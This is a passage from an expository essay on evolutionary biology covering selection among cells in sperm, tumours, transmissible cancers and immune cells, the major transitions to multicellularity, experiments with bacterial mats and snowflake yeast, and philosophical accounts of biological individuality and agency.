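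Neville and colleagues estimated that 3–5% of sperm from middle-aged and older men carry a disease-causing mutation, and that selection raises the risk of known ones two- to three-fold. *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk*, from 2026, counts only known driver mutations and estimates that 0.35% of sperm carry one at age 30 and 2.0% at age 60. These mutations do the father little harm. In the Price equation for whole organisms, their increase in sperm would count as transmission, although selection among cells produces much of it.

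### Tumours as populations

The cells of a tumour form a family tree. The trunk is the set of mutations that all the cells share, and the branches are *subclones*, groups of cells with further mutations of their own. If selection ended when the tumour formed, the subclones would differ only by chance.

TRACERx, a British study of lung cancer, tests for selection within tumours by taking samples from several parts of each one. Frankell, Dietzen and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx*, sequenced 1,644 samples from 421 patients. They could build evolutionary trees for 401 tumours, with an average of 4.2 driver mutations on the trunk and 2.8 on the branches. In adenocarcinoma, the most common type in the study, they detected selection on the branches in 22 of 40 common cancer genes. Across all types, patients whose tumours contained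 a large, recent expansion of one subclone relapsed or died sooner.

Not every branch of a tumour grows because of an advantage. In the adenocarcinomas, subclones that had taken over at least one sampled region had about twice as many protein-changing mutations in cancer genes as expected by chance. The other subclones had 1.33 times the expected number, which is barely distinguishable from no selection. In squamous cell carcinoma, the second main type, Frankell and colleagues found no significant selection on the branches when they combined all the cancer genes, but they did find it in some individual genes. *Moving beyond the neutral-Darwinian dichotomy to inform precision oncology* describes a neutral model in which a tumour diversifies mostly by drift after its first driver mutations. That model seems to fit many branches but not the large ones.

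Many different mutations can start or speed up this process. *Analysis of 10,478 cancer genomes identifies candidate driver genes* lists 330 candidate genes from 35 types of cancer. Selection among a tumour's cells normally stops when the patient dies, because the cells cannot reach another body.

### Cancers that outlived their first body

A few cancers can spread from one host to another. Canine transmissible venereal tumour spreads when living cancer cells pass between dogs during mating. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* explains that tumours in different dogs share the same rearranged chromosomes and the same mobile element inserted beside a growth gene, so they must descend from one original tumour. The cell line now infects dogs in at least 90 countries.

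These tumour cells have also repeatedly picked up mitochondria from their hosts. Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and have their own small genome. In an asexual lineage, harmful mutations may build up in that genome until the cells work badly, and taking in fresh mitochondria could repair the damage.

Tasmanian devils spread two such cancers by biting each other. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* uses 119 tumour genomes to date the origin of the first to about 1986 and the second to about 2011. Devils usually live five or six years in the wild, so the older cell line has outlived the devil it arose in by decades. *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* attributes this to adaptations for moving between hosts.

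The older devil cancer began as a cell in one devil, but its lineage now behaves like a parasite species and is still evolving. *Evolution and lineage dynamics of a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* traces 648 of its tumours to five early branches. Three spread widely and two died out, and one of the survivors has replaced others at several sites. This pattern could be partly chance, but the same DNA gains and losses have occurred independently in different tumours, which points to selection.

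### Selection that the body uses

The immune system improves its antibodies, the proteins that stick to invaders, through selection. After an infection, immune cells called B cells gather in temporary structures known as germinal centres, where they mutate their antibody genes at a very high rate. Cells whose antibodies bind the invader more strongly capture more of it, which earns them more growth signals from other immune cells. These B cells divide, and some of their descendants mutate again, while many of the cells that bind less strongly die.

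*Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, from 2026, describes more than a hundred repeats of this process, all starting from the same type of B cell. Selection was noisy in each repeat but consistently favored the same direction, and the repeats ended with similar improvements. Mutation was also biased towards certain changes, which narrowed the possible routes.

The body also adjusts the mutation rate. A very successful B cell divides several times in quick succession, with no test of binding between divisions. If each division had a 20% chance of spoiling the antibody, only about a quarter of the cell's descendants would still have a working version after six divisions. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* found that mouse B cells mostly avoid this loss by suppressing mutation until these rapid divisions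 are nearly over.

Selection among B cells helps the body because a B cell multiplies by doing something the body needs. A tumour cell can multiply by failing to respond to signals to stop dividing, which does not benefit the body. The high mutation rate in B cells is also mostly limited to antibody genes, and the selection ends when the germinal centre breaks up.

### Defences, and how well they work

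The main defence against selfish chromosomes is meiosis, which usually gives both chromosomes in a pair an equal chance of being passed on. When one gains an advantage, other genes can restore equal odds. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called Dox on the X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. But a gene on another chromosome, which began as a copy of Dox, makes small RNAs that silence it. Selection tends to restore an even sex ratio, so it favours suppressors like this one. Presgraves and colleagues report that Dox now rarely distorts the sex ratio in nature. Yet *D. simulans* and two closely related species have accumulated many more copies of Dox in about 250,000 years, along with new silencing genes, which looks like an unresolved arms race.

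Cells also silence mobile DNA with small RNAs and chemical marks. The elements rarely move, but silencing by the host may not be the only reason. *Coexistence vs collapse in transposon populations* argues that elements without their own enzymes suppress the ones they depend on. It also raises the question of why hosts would have suppressed mobile DNA so well when viruses, a much greater threat, still copy themselves fast. Both explanations could be right. Either way, silencing came too late to keep LINEs and SINEs from filling a third of our genome.

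The first defence against rogue cells is DNA repair, which reduces the supply of mutations. The others act after a mutation has occurred. The protein made by TP53 can stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it kill itself. TP53 is mutated in 3% of cheek cells but 69% of head and neck cancers, which suggests that this defence blocks many tumours. There is similar evidence for immune surveillance, the defence that the LessWrong commenter wanted a supervising AI to imitate. The gene B2M helps cells display fragments of their proteins to the immune system. Losing B2M gives cells little or no advantage in the healthy lining of the mouth, but the loss is common in head and neck cancers, and Frankell and colleagues found nine cases in which separate branches of a lung tumour had each lost copies of the gene.

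The great majority of cells with cancer-related mutations never form a tumour, so by that measure these defences work extremely well. But selection among cells also weakens them, because a cell that loses TP53 or B2M escapes a restraint that still limits its neighbours. One branch of the older Tasmanian devil cancer has lost part of its DNA repair and now mutates much faster than the rest.

Selection among whole organisms does less to maintain the defences late in life. The biologist Peter Medawar explained why in the early 1950s. If accidents and infections killed 3% of adults every year, only about 22% of 20-year-olds would reach 70, and most of those would already have had all their children. A mutation that weakened a defence at 70 would hardly reduce the number of descendants, so selection would barely oppose it. George Williams added in 1957 that selection can favour such a mutation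 if it helps earlier in life. A gene that raised births before 40 by 1% could spread despite causing fatal cancers at 70, unless those deaths reduced the number of surviving descendants by more than 1%, for example by depriving grandchildren of help.

The body's defences against favoured clones may be weak throughout life, with old age revealing the weakness more than causing it. *Detecting and quantifying clonal selection in somatic stem cells* found that favoured blood clones arise at a roughly constant rate from early childhood to about age 50. Most need decades to become large enough to matter. The cells that lead to children are better protected. Neville and colleagues found that men's blood gains 7.6 times as many single-letter mutations per year as their sperm, for the same length of DNA, as expected if selection among organisms favours maintaining the body mainly while it can reproduce.

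## How separate replicators become one individual

The distant ancestors of a mammal's cells lived alone, and selection acted on each cell separately, but now it acts mostly on whole mammals. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped this change with several others as the *major transitions* in evolution. As *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* quotes them, things that could replicate independently before such a transition "can only replicate as parts of a larger unit after it".

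Genes that once copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes. A bacterium settled inside another microbe, and the pair became the complex cell from which animals, plants and fungi descend. Some of these cells stayed together after dividing and became bodies, and some insects came to live in colonies where most members never breed. The original list of these transitions also included human language, but critics objected that language does not involve free-living things merging into a larger individual. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* gives a shorter, uncontroversial list: the first cells, complex cells, multicellular bodies and insect societies.

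*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses the biologist David Queller's distinction between *fraternal* transitions, which join relatives such as the cells of a body, and *egalitarian* transitions, which join unrelated partners such as the two microbes. Relatives have little reason for conflict at first, but they need a way to reproduce as a group. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that unrelated partners need a way to pass to the next generation together.

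In both kinds of transition, a part that puts its resources into copying itself will outgrow parts that put theirs into the group, even if the group then fails. Groups can succeed only if selection among them outweighs selection within them.

### The one-cell bottleneck

Most animals pass through a single-cell stage, the fertilised egg. Biologists call such a stage a *bottleneck*, and some arithmetic shows why it matters.

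Suppose half the cells in a population are cooperators, which help their group but reproduce less as a result, and the other half are cheats, which don't help. If each cooperator is scored as 1 and each cheat as 0, the variance among all the cells is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If every group grows from one cell, each group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of cheats, so all of the variance, 0.25, is between groups. If every group starts with ten cells drawn at random, most groups are mixed, with proportions of cooperators clustered around one half. The variance of an average of ten random draws is a tenth of the variance of a single draw, so only 0.025 is between groups and the other 0.225 is within them.

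Selection needs variance, so this split limits what it can do at each level. Suppose a cell leaves one copy, plus B times the share of cooperators in its group, minus c if it is a cooperator itself. The Price equation then divides into two parts:

mean fitness × change in cooperators' share = (B − c) × variance between groups − c × variance within groups

Suppose B is 0.3 and c is 0.05. With one founding cell per group, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Mean fitness is 1.125, so cooperators rise from 50% to 55.6% in one generation. With ten founding cells and the same B and c, the between-group part shrinks to 0.00625 and the within-group part is −0.01125, so cooperators fall from 50% to 49.6%. In this model, cooperators spread only if B is greater than c times the number of founding cells.

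A bottleneck stops cheats from spreading through the generations as a minority in every body, though they can still arise by mutation as a body grows. If 10% of the cells that can start offspring are mutants and each offspring starts from one cell, 10% of offspring will be made entirely of mutant cells and the other 90% will start with none. The few affected offspring suffer the full harm, and selection among bodies can remove them. If each offspring started from ten cells, about 65% would start with at least one mutant cell, which could then multiply again.

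### Germ lines and policing

Many animals also set aside a *germ line*, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, early in life. Selection among skin cells can still favor fast-dividing mutants, and this can kill the animal, but the mutants die with the body unless they become a transmissible cancer. Mutations that spread within the germ line can be inherited, as the selfish mutations in sperm-making cells show.

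*Policing* leaves the variation in place but reduces what a part can gain by cheating. Fair meiosis polices chromosomes, and honeybee workers police each other. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son but 0.25 to the queen's son, her brother, so she would gain by laying eggs herself.

A honeybee worker's relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with, which is often ten or more. With ten equally successful fathers, the average relatedness between workers is 0.1 × 0.75 for full sisters plus 0.9 × 0.25 for half-sisters, or 0.30. A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half of that, 0.15, which is less than her relatedness of 0.25 to a brother, the queen's son. More copies of her genes therefore survive if she destroys other workers' eggs and leaves the queen's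 alone, and honeybee workers do eat most of each other's eggs. If the queen had mated only once, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son would be 0.375, and she would no longer have this reason to destroy other workers' eggs.

The Price equation expresses selection within a group as the variance in a trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against that trait. Bottlenecks reduce the variance and policing reduces the slope, so a group can do without one if the other is effective. Insect colonies seem to have begun with something like a bottleneck. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, colonies with sterile workers evolved only where a single female founded the colony after mating with one male for life. A worker in such a colony was, on average, as closely related to her siblings as she would have been to her own offspring.

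### Bacterial mats that reproduce through their cheats

Bottlenecks and policing require groups that already reproduce, which a loose clump of cells doesn't do reliably. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group's surroundings could make reproduction possible. For example, bacterial mats might grow around the reeds in a pond, with the gaps between the reeds keeping the mats separate. When a mat sinks, cells from another mat can settle on the empty reed and grow into a mat like the one they came from. The mats then have births, deaths and heredity, although they have evolved no means of reproducing.

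Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) put this idea into practice in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, using glass vials instead of reeds. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* uses up the oxygen in still broth, which favours mutants that make glue and form a mat at the surface. Making glue takes energy, so cells that make none soon spread through the mat, which eventually collapses.

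In the main treatment, mats reproduced through these cheats. Each generation began with a single type of mat-former. After six days, the mat had to be intact and had to have produced cheats. The researchers moved the cheats to a fresh vial, where they had three days to produce mat-formers again by mutation. One colony of the most common mat-former then founded the next generation.

In a first trial, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation. The researchers then started again with 15 populations of eight lines each, and replaced every line that failed with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, usually from the same population. About five of the eight lines needed replacing in each generation. After ten generations, the evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors, but their mats contained fewer cells.

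The control treatment had the same bottleneck and the same replacement of failed lines, except that mat-formers founded both stages. These lines also improved, but the improved growth of their cells was enough to explain it. So a bottleneck and selection among groups did not by themselves favour anything beyond what already helped the cells. Favouring something more seems to require a life cycle in which a group needs something from its cells other than growth, such as switching type on time.

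The most successful line had evolved a way to switch a gene that controls the glue on and off. A mutation in a DNA repair gene made copying slip more often on runs of the letter G, including one in the glue-controlling gene. Gaining a G turned that gene off, and losing it turned the gene back on. The mutation arose in one line, whose descendants took over all eight places in the population.

Later experiments support this account. Doulcier and colleagues took the successful line through ten more generations, with the switch working in some cultures and disabled in others. Lines with a working switch died out less often, and a new switch evolved through a different repair gene in one of the treatments without it. In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues let cells from different lines compete during the dispersal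 stage. This favoured fast-growing cells at the expense of traits that helped the group, as the variance argument predicts when lines mix.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpret the rise in line fitness and fall in cell fitness as a sign that selection was shifting from cells to groups. That may be right, but the two measures cover different periods. They counted cells at the end of the six-day mat stage and offspring mats after the whole nine-day cycle. Over many cycles, cells in a successful line also leave more descendants, because the line survives. The conflict is therefore between short-term and long-term success, and long-term success mattered because the researchers replaced lines that failed.

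### Selection among lineages

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) ran a similar contest for three years with four populations of eight lineages. Each lineage had to keep alternating between a type that formed mats and one that didn't. A randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced any that failed to switch. One population died out. In two others, a DNA repair gene stopped working, and mutation rates across the genome rose 300-fold or more.

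The fourth population evolved a more precise solution. A stretch of seven DNA letters near the start of a control gene began to duplicate and drop out. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra seven letters scramble everything after them and turn the gene off, and removing them turns it back on. Repeated stretches are prone to copying slips, and with six copies, slips in this gene were more than 10,000 times as frequent as they were originally. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

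Each mutation had spread because it produced the type of cell that did well at that moment. But many mutations can produce the same type of cell, and some left a lineage much better able to make the next switch. Selection among lineages could act on that difference, unlike selection among cells in one vial. In a follow-up, the researchers started 32 lineages with one extra copy of the stretch, cut the population size to a thirtieth and required a switch every day. The lineages that made the first switch by losing their extra copy all died out at the second. By the end, the surviving lineages had an average of eight extra copies.

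Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived because they strictly enforced deaths and replacements. They think such strong selection among lineages is probably rare in nature but does occur in disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing to escape immune systems. Many of those bacteria have similar repeated stretches in their genes.

### Snowflake yeast

The yeast experiments in William Ratcliff's lab have run longer and produced much bigger groups. In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) deleted a gene that yeast cells need to separate after dividing. The cells stay attached and form branching, snowflake-shaped clusters. When a cluster becomes too crowded, a branch breaks off and starts a new cluster. All the cells on a branch descend from the cell at its base, so these clusters have a kind of one-cell bottleneck without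 having evolved one.

Every day the researchers let the clusters grow and kept those that sank fastest, which favours large ones. After 600 days, or about 3,000 generations, the average cluster radius in the five populations that grew without oxygen had increased from 16 to 434 micrometres. The average cluster's volume had grown about 20,000-fold, and its number of cells had risen from around 100 to 450,000. Populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because too little oxygen reaches the inside of a large cluster. The cells in the large clusters had become longer, and their branches wrapped around each other, so a cluster could hold together after some of its links had broken. These clusters had evolved from being weaker than gelatin to being as tough as wood.

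In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the populations to day 1,000. In all ten, yeast with four sets of chromosomes instead of two had become dominant by day 50. Extra chromosomes make cells bigger and longer, which makes clusters bigger. When the researchers engineered yeast with four sets and competed it against yeast with two, its share rose from 53% to 82% in three days of selection for fast sinking.

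Yeast with four sets of chromosomes usually goes back to two within a few hundred generations, so something was maintaining the extra sets. Tong and colleagues took yeast from day 1,000 and grew it on agar, where small clusters do better. After 70 days, 22 of 40 populations had lost DNA. Selection on cluster size had therefore been maintaining the extra chromosomes in the cells. According to Bozdag, the experiment has now passed 1,500 days, and the changes have reduced the fitness of single cells.

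Yeast can also form groups when separate cells clump together, which is a much easier way to become large. But a clump can contain several lineages, which reintroduces variance within the group. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* describes an emerging consensus that lasting adaptation of groups depends on growth from a single lineage. Outside cells can still join a group that grows this way. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes single-celled yeast that attach to snowflake clusters, sink with them and grow faster than the cells that formed the cluster.

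Snowflake clusters still have no germ line or specialised cells. They reproduce, vary and pass on their size, so selection can act on them, but few people would call a cluster an organism in the same sense as a mouse. This suggests that individuality comes in degrees.

### Three ways to measure individuality

Godfrey-Smith scores a group on three scales in his 2009 book: how narrow a bottleneck it passes through when it reproduces, how much it leaves reproduction to specialised parts, and how integrated it is (how much its parts depend on each other and share a boundary). A mouse scores high on all three, and a herd of buffalo scores low. The scales measure how clearly a group reproduces as a group, which is what matters for ordinary natural selection among groups.

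Queller and his colleague Joan Strassmann look at the outcome instead. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, they define an organism as a unit whose parts have all evolved to be highly cooperative, with very little conflict. This comes close to the unity of purpose that some philosophers look for in an agent. They treat cooperation and conflict as separate axes because a group can be low on both, like strangers on a bus, or high on both. Their survey *Beyond society* (2009) concludes that a one-cell start, a separate germ line and even physical contact between the parts are not essential to an organism. On this view, Godfrey-Smith's first two scales describe common causes of individuality but aren't part of its definition.

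Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, want a test that would work even on an unfamiliar planet, where nobody knows in advance what reproduces or where the boundaries are. They propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information about itself from the past into the future. The basic quantity is the *mutual information* between a system's state now, S, and its state later, S′:

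I(S; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S′ | S) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the present state. A system that spends half its time in each of two states carries one bit forward if it always keeps its state from one moment to the next, about 0.53 bits if it keeps its state 90% of the time, and none if it changes at random.

To find individuals, one divides the measured variables into a system and an environment, and looks for the division in which the system's current state best predicts its future state. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables allow 2^n − 2 such divisions, which is more than a million for 20 variables. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish organismal, colonial and driven forms of individuality, which differ in how much they depend on the environment and how much information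 they inherit.

This measure doesn't require reproduction, so it could apply to the persisting things that Doolittle writes about. But it also gives high scores to things that nobody thinks selection has shaped. A pond whose temperature drifts slowly would score quite well, although a stone that never changes scores zero because there is no uncertainty for its past to remove. A high score is therefore evidence that something holds together over time, but it doesn't show whether that thing varies or competes with others of its kind.

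### A grove, a hive and an animal with its microbes

The measures give the same result for mice, so harder cases test them better. One is Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah with roughly 47,000 trunks on one root system.

| | Pando | Honeybee colony | Animal with its gut microbes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | One seed at the start, but new trunks grow from many-celled buds | One queen, with sperm from several males | One cell for the animal, but usually none for the microbial community |
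| Germ line | None | Queens and males | In the animal only |
| Integration | Moderate: shared roots, but trunks can live apart | High | Varies with the microbe |
| Cooperation | Moderate | Very high | Varies with the microbe |
| Conflict | Low | Low, except when queens fight | Varies with the microbe |
| Self-prediction | Probably high | Probably high | Probably high in a healthy adult, lower after illness or a change of diet |

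Pando counts as one plant among the aspens that have grown from seed, and selection can act on it as a member of that population. It is also a population of trunks. Because Pando has no separate germ line, a mutation in one trunk can pass into its pollen and to the trunks that sprout from its roots, and nothing in Pando suppresses that spread. Conflict among the trunks is low mainly because they are nearly identical genetically, so selection among them has little variation to act on. Pando's individuality may therefore weaken slowly as mutations build up.

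The hive has the opposite profile. When a queen has mated with ten males, only about 30% of the genetic variance among workers is between colonies, compared with all of it when groups grow from a single cell. But workers hardly ever reproduce, so most of the differences among them have no effect on who leaves offspring, and the colony has much less conflict than the bottleneck alone would predict. Early in the twentieth century the entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared an ant queen to an animal's egg and the castes of workers to its tissues, as *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* recounts. The comparison works well for honeybees for most of the year. But when a colony reproduces, the rival young queens fight to the death, and *Contextual organismality* concludes that the most cooperative of groups begins in intense conflict. A colony's place on Queller and Strassmann's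 axes therefore changes over time.

*Revising the Superorganism* adds that Wheeler regarded colonies as individuals both in how they evolve and in how they function, while biologists now usually mean only that colonies are units of selection. A group can be an individual in one sense but not the other, and the argument about animals and their microbes depends largely on this distinction.

A human body contains about as many microbes as human cells. Biologists call an animal together with its microbes a *holobiont*, and in 2008 Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg and Eugene Rosenberg proposed that selection acts on it as a unit. Critics such as Nancy Moran and Daniel Sloan replied that most microbes don't pass reliably from parent to young, so a successful combination of animal and microbes has no offspring that resemble it. Both sides agree that microbes can be vital to an animal's health.

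How far a helpful strain of bacteria spreads can depend heavily on whether young animals get it from their parents. Suppose half the animals in a population carry such a strain and leave 1.2 young for every 1.0 that the others leave. If all the young get their bacteria from a parent, carriers rise to 54.5% in the next generation. If 30% do, and the rest pick up bacteria from surroundings where half are the helpful kind, carriers rise to 51.4%. If all the young pick up bacteria from those surroundings, carriers stay at 50%.

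Defenders of the holobiont can answer with Roughgarden's model, in which successful hosts enrich the common pool of microbes that young hosts draw on. This works unless a host gene is useful only alongside one particular strain. Young hosts pick up microbes at random, which separates the gene from the strain in every generation, so selection can't build up adaptations that depend on keeping them together. Free-moving microbes can also benefit at their host's expense. For example, a gut bacterium may reach more new hosts by causing diarrhoea.

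How far a microbe has merged with its host differs from one partner to the next, even within one animal. *Carsonella*, a bacterium that makes nutrients for sap-feeding insects, passes from mother to egg, and a lineage of it dies out if its host insects do. It is well on the way to becoming part of them, as the ancestors of mitochondria became part of our cells. A bacterium that the same insect picks up from a leaf gains nothing from the insect's offspring unless it happens to reach them.

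## What counts as an agent in biology

Biologists often explain what an animal does by what it wants. They might say that a honeybee worker eats other workers' eggs because she wants the colony to raise the queen's sons instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses this example but thinks the bee's nervous system is too simple for her to really want anything. Saying that she wants this is shorthand for the evolutionary explanation that workers who ate such eggs passed on more copies of their genes.

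Whether the bee is an agent depends partly on which of the four senses Okasha distinguishes is meant. In the weakest sense, an agent is anything whose movements have a cause inside it, like a beating heart. In AI research, an agent senses its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour, so a thermostat qualifies. Economists require consistent choices, and philosophers usually require actions that stem from beliefs and desires. The bee is an agent in at least the first two senses.

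### Unity of purpose

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha asks when it helps to treat an evolved thing as an agent. Biologists can say what a stag's antlers are for without saying that the stag wants anything. Explaining its traits by what the stag as a whole wants adds the assumption that they evolved because they all contributed to one overall goal, the stag's fitness. Okasha calls this *unity of purpose*. Talk of goals captures a real pattern that a list of separate functions would miss when the traits have this unity, but hinders understanding when they don't.

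He gives two real cases of failure and one imaginary one. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome that destroys all their Y-bearing sperm. Most of a male's traits help him to have offspring, but this one reduces his supply of sperm. It spread because an X that reaches all of a male's offspring, instead of half, leaves more copies of itself even if he has 40% fewer offspring.

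In the second case, an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws on the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The fluke has to reach a sheep to complete its life cycle. Unlike the ant's foraging, this climbing benefits the fluke rather than the ant.

In an imaginary case, a gene makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack it. Suppose four pups in a litter of eight carry the gene, and two carriers and two non-carriers would normally survive. If killing the four non-carriers leaves enough milk for three carriers to survive, the mother raises three pups instead of four, but three survivors carry the gene instead of two. The gene can spread even though none of the mother's goals explains the killing.

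Fair meiosis and the body's other defences against selfish parts usually prevent such conflicts. According to Okasha, this is why biologists can treat most animals as agents most of the time.

Okasha distinguishes this from treating natural selection itself as an agent, as when people say that selection "chose" a trait. Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, reports that Okasha thinks this second way of talking often goes too far. Selection can't compare likely results and pick the best, as a person choosing could, and Okasha finds no general theoretical reason to expect it to maximise fitness. For example, trees grew taller in an arms race for light, but a forester choosing on their behalf would have kept them all short.

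Wilson objects to unity of purpose mainly because it comes in degrees. If one selfish gene were enough to destroy it, hardly any organism would qualify as an agent. If some conflict is acceptable, it's unclear when a biologist should treat the gene, rather than the organism, as the agent. In some flowering plants, for example, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from producing pollen. Okasha says this can be a goal of those genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that we could equally say the plant tolerates it, since human agents also live with a good deal of inner conflict.

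Wilson is probably right that there is no exact cut-off, but Okasha's idea can work without one. Unity matters because internal conflict makes predictions based on a single goal fail, and these predictions can fail for some traits but not others. For example, the fly's supposed goal of having offspring predicts its courtship well but its sperm count badly.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett required less of an agent. He described three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics, and the *design stance* on what the thing is for. In the *intentional stance*, we assume that the thing has beliefs and desires and predict that it will act rationally on them.

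When a predator comes near its young, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. Carolyn Ristau found that the display closely follows the predator's position and movements. Someone who assumes that the plover wants to lead a fox away can predict that the bird will adjust when the fox turns, without knowing anything about the bird's nerves. For Dennett, all that matters is whether this assumption helps people predict behaviour and think of experiments, and there is no further question about whether the plover really has the desire.

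Okasha accepts that there may be no sharp line between real and "as if" desires, but points out that some cases are clear. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, though they seem to study the ground and plan a route. Crediting the spider with a plan might predict where it goes, but would give the wrong explanation of how it gets there.

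### Selfish genes

Richard Dawkins applied the language of goals to genes in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Biologists who take this view ask how a trait helps a gene variant leave more copies, as if the variant were trying to outnumber its rivals. "Selfish" describes the gene's effects, since a gene has no motives. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, treat this "as if" language as useful but consider genes poor candidates for having goals of their own.

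The gene's-eye view is most useful when an organism lacks unity of purpose. Destroying half of its own sperm makes no sense as a fly's strategy, but it does once we ask which gene benefits. Still, a gene is an agent only in a thin sense. According to Wilson, Okasha grants that genes show neither goal-directed nor flexible behaviour, so the only reason to call them agents is that they can have adaptations. Wilson adds that a gene may have unity of purpose simply because biologists assign it only one purpose.

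Biologists also disagree about what the "gene" is. Dawkins means a gene variant, wherever its copies are. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, prefers to treat the physical piece of DNA in one body as the agent. He has in mind conflicts between the genes that a young animal gets from its mother and those it gets from its father. The father's genes gain nothing from young that the mother later has with other males, so they can benefit from making her present offspring take more from her. A gene variant can't be on one side of this conflict, because it may come from the mother in one animal and from the father in another. Gardner also thinks that a gene in his sense can be altruistic, since it can help copies of itself in other bodies.

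### The organism as a maximiser

Gardner and Alan Grafen, another evolutionary biologist, argue that mathematics can show which things to treat as agents and what goals to give them. For most organisms, they say the goal is to maximise *inclusive fitness*, an idea from the biologist William Hamilton. *The inclusive fitness controversy* defines it as the sum of the effects that an organism's behaviour has on reproductive success, weighted by degree of relatedness.

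Biologists can check whether a honeybee worker acts as if she wanted to maximise her inclusive fitness by observing when she eats other workers' eggs, a behaviour called policing. If she eats an egg and the colony raises one more of the queen's sons instead, her inclusive fitness changes by the difference in her relatedness to the two males. She gains 0.10 if the queen mated with ten males and loses 0.125 if the queen mated only once, so a worker maximising inclusive fitness would eat the egg only in the first case.

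Gardner thinks testable predictions like this justify talk of agents. To work out the best value of a trait, a biologist must first decide whom it should be best for, and in what respect. Gardner finds the answer in a theorem published in 1930 by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which is roughly that natural selection tends to raise average fitness. He interprets the theorem to mean that the individual organism is the agent and its fitness is the goal. When relatives affect each other's reproduction, the goal becomes inclusive fitness.

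Okasha warns that Fisher's theorem gives no firm reason to expect perfect adaptation. Gardner agrees, but says that biologists can calculate an optimum without believing that any organism reaches it, just as physicists use point masses without believing they exist. The result for inclusive fitness has a more serious limitation. It depends on what *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* calls additivity, meaning that the effects of different individuals' behaviour add up. This condition fails if two helpers together can save a nest that neither could save alone.

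Gardner extends the argument to groups. A group counts as a fitness-maximising agent only if selection within it is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones. This condition is close to Okasha's unity of purpose, but Gardner and Okasha still disagree slightly about what counts as a group adaptation. If every deer in a herd of clones runs fast, Okasha would call speed an adaptation of each deer but not of the herd. Gardner replies that the best speed for each deer is also the best for the herd, so both descriptions give the same predictions and are valid.

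Gardner's method identifies whose fitness to calculate, but not whether that thing can act in the ordinary sense. Wilson mentions the cactus, which biologists can treat as an agent whose spines are a strategy against animals that eat it.

### Levin's continuum

The biologist Michael Levin thinks that many living things, including single cells, really have goals. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he rejects any sharp line between true cognition and "just physics". He places things on a scale according to the most efficient way to change their behaviour. An engineer has to rebuild part of a mechanical clock, but can reset a thermostat without knowing how it will reach the new temperature. One can train a dog with rewards and persuade a person with an argument.

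Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, define an agent as a system that can promote its goals. Even the simplest agent must keep working towards a goal despite difficulties and be able to reach it from different starting points. A thermostat meets this standard, but a lump of granite doesn't. Levin and Resnik also count viruses as possible agents.

Agents in this sense differ in how far their goals extend in space and time. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the region that a system can measure and try to affect. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* describes cancer as a shrinking of this region, in which cells that once helped maintain a whole organ come to treat the rest of the body as their surroundings.

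Levin and Resnik support their view with experiments. Flatworms' heads degenerate in barium, which Levin and Resnik describe as a completely new problem for the worms. The worms soon grow new heads that tolerate barium, after raising the activity of only a few genes. In another experiment, a 24-hour treatment led a vertebrate's leg to regenerate over a year and a half.

The leg is the weaker evidence, because a brief trigger can also start a long process in something without goals, such as a washing machine. The flatworm's response is harder to explain as a fixed routine, although selection may have given the worms a general way to cope with unfamiliar stress.

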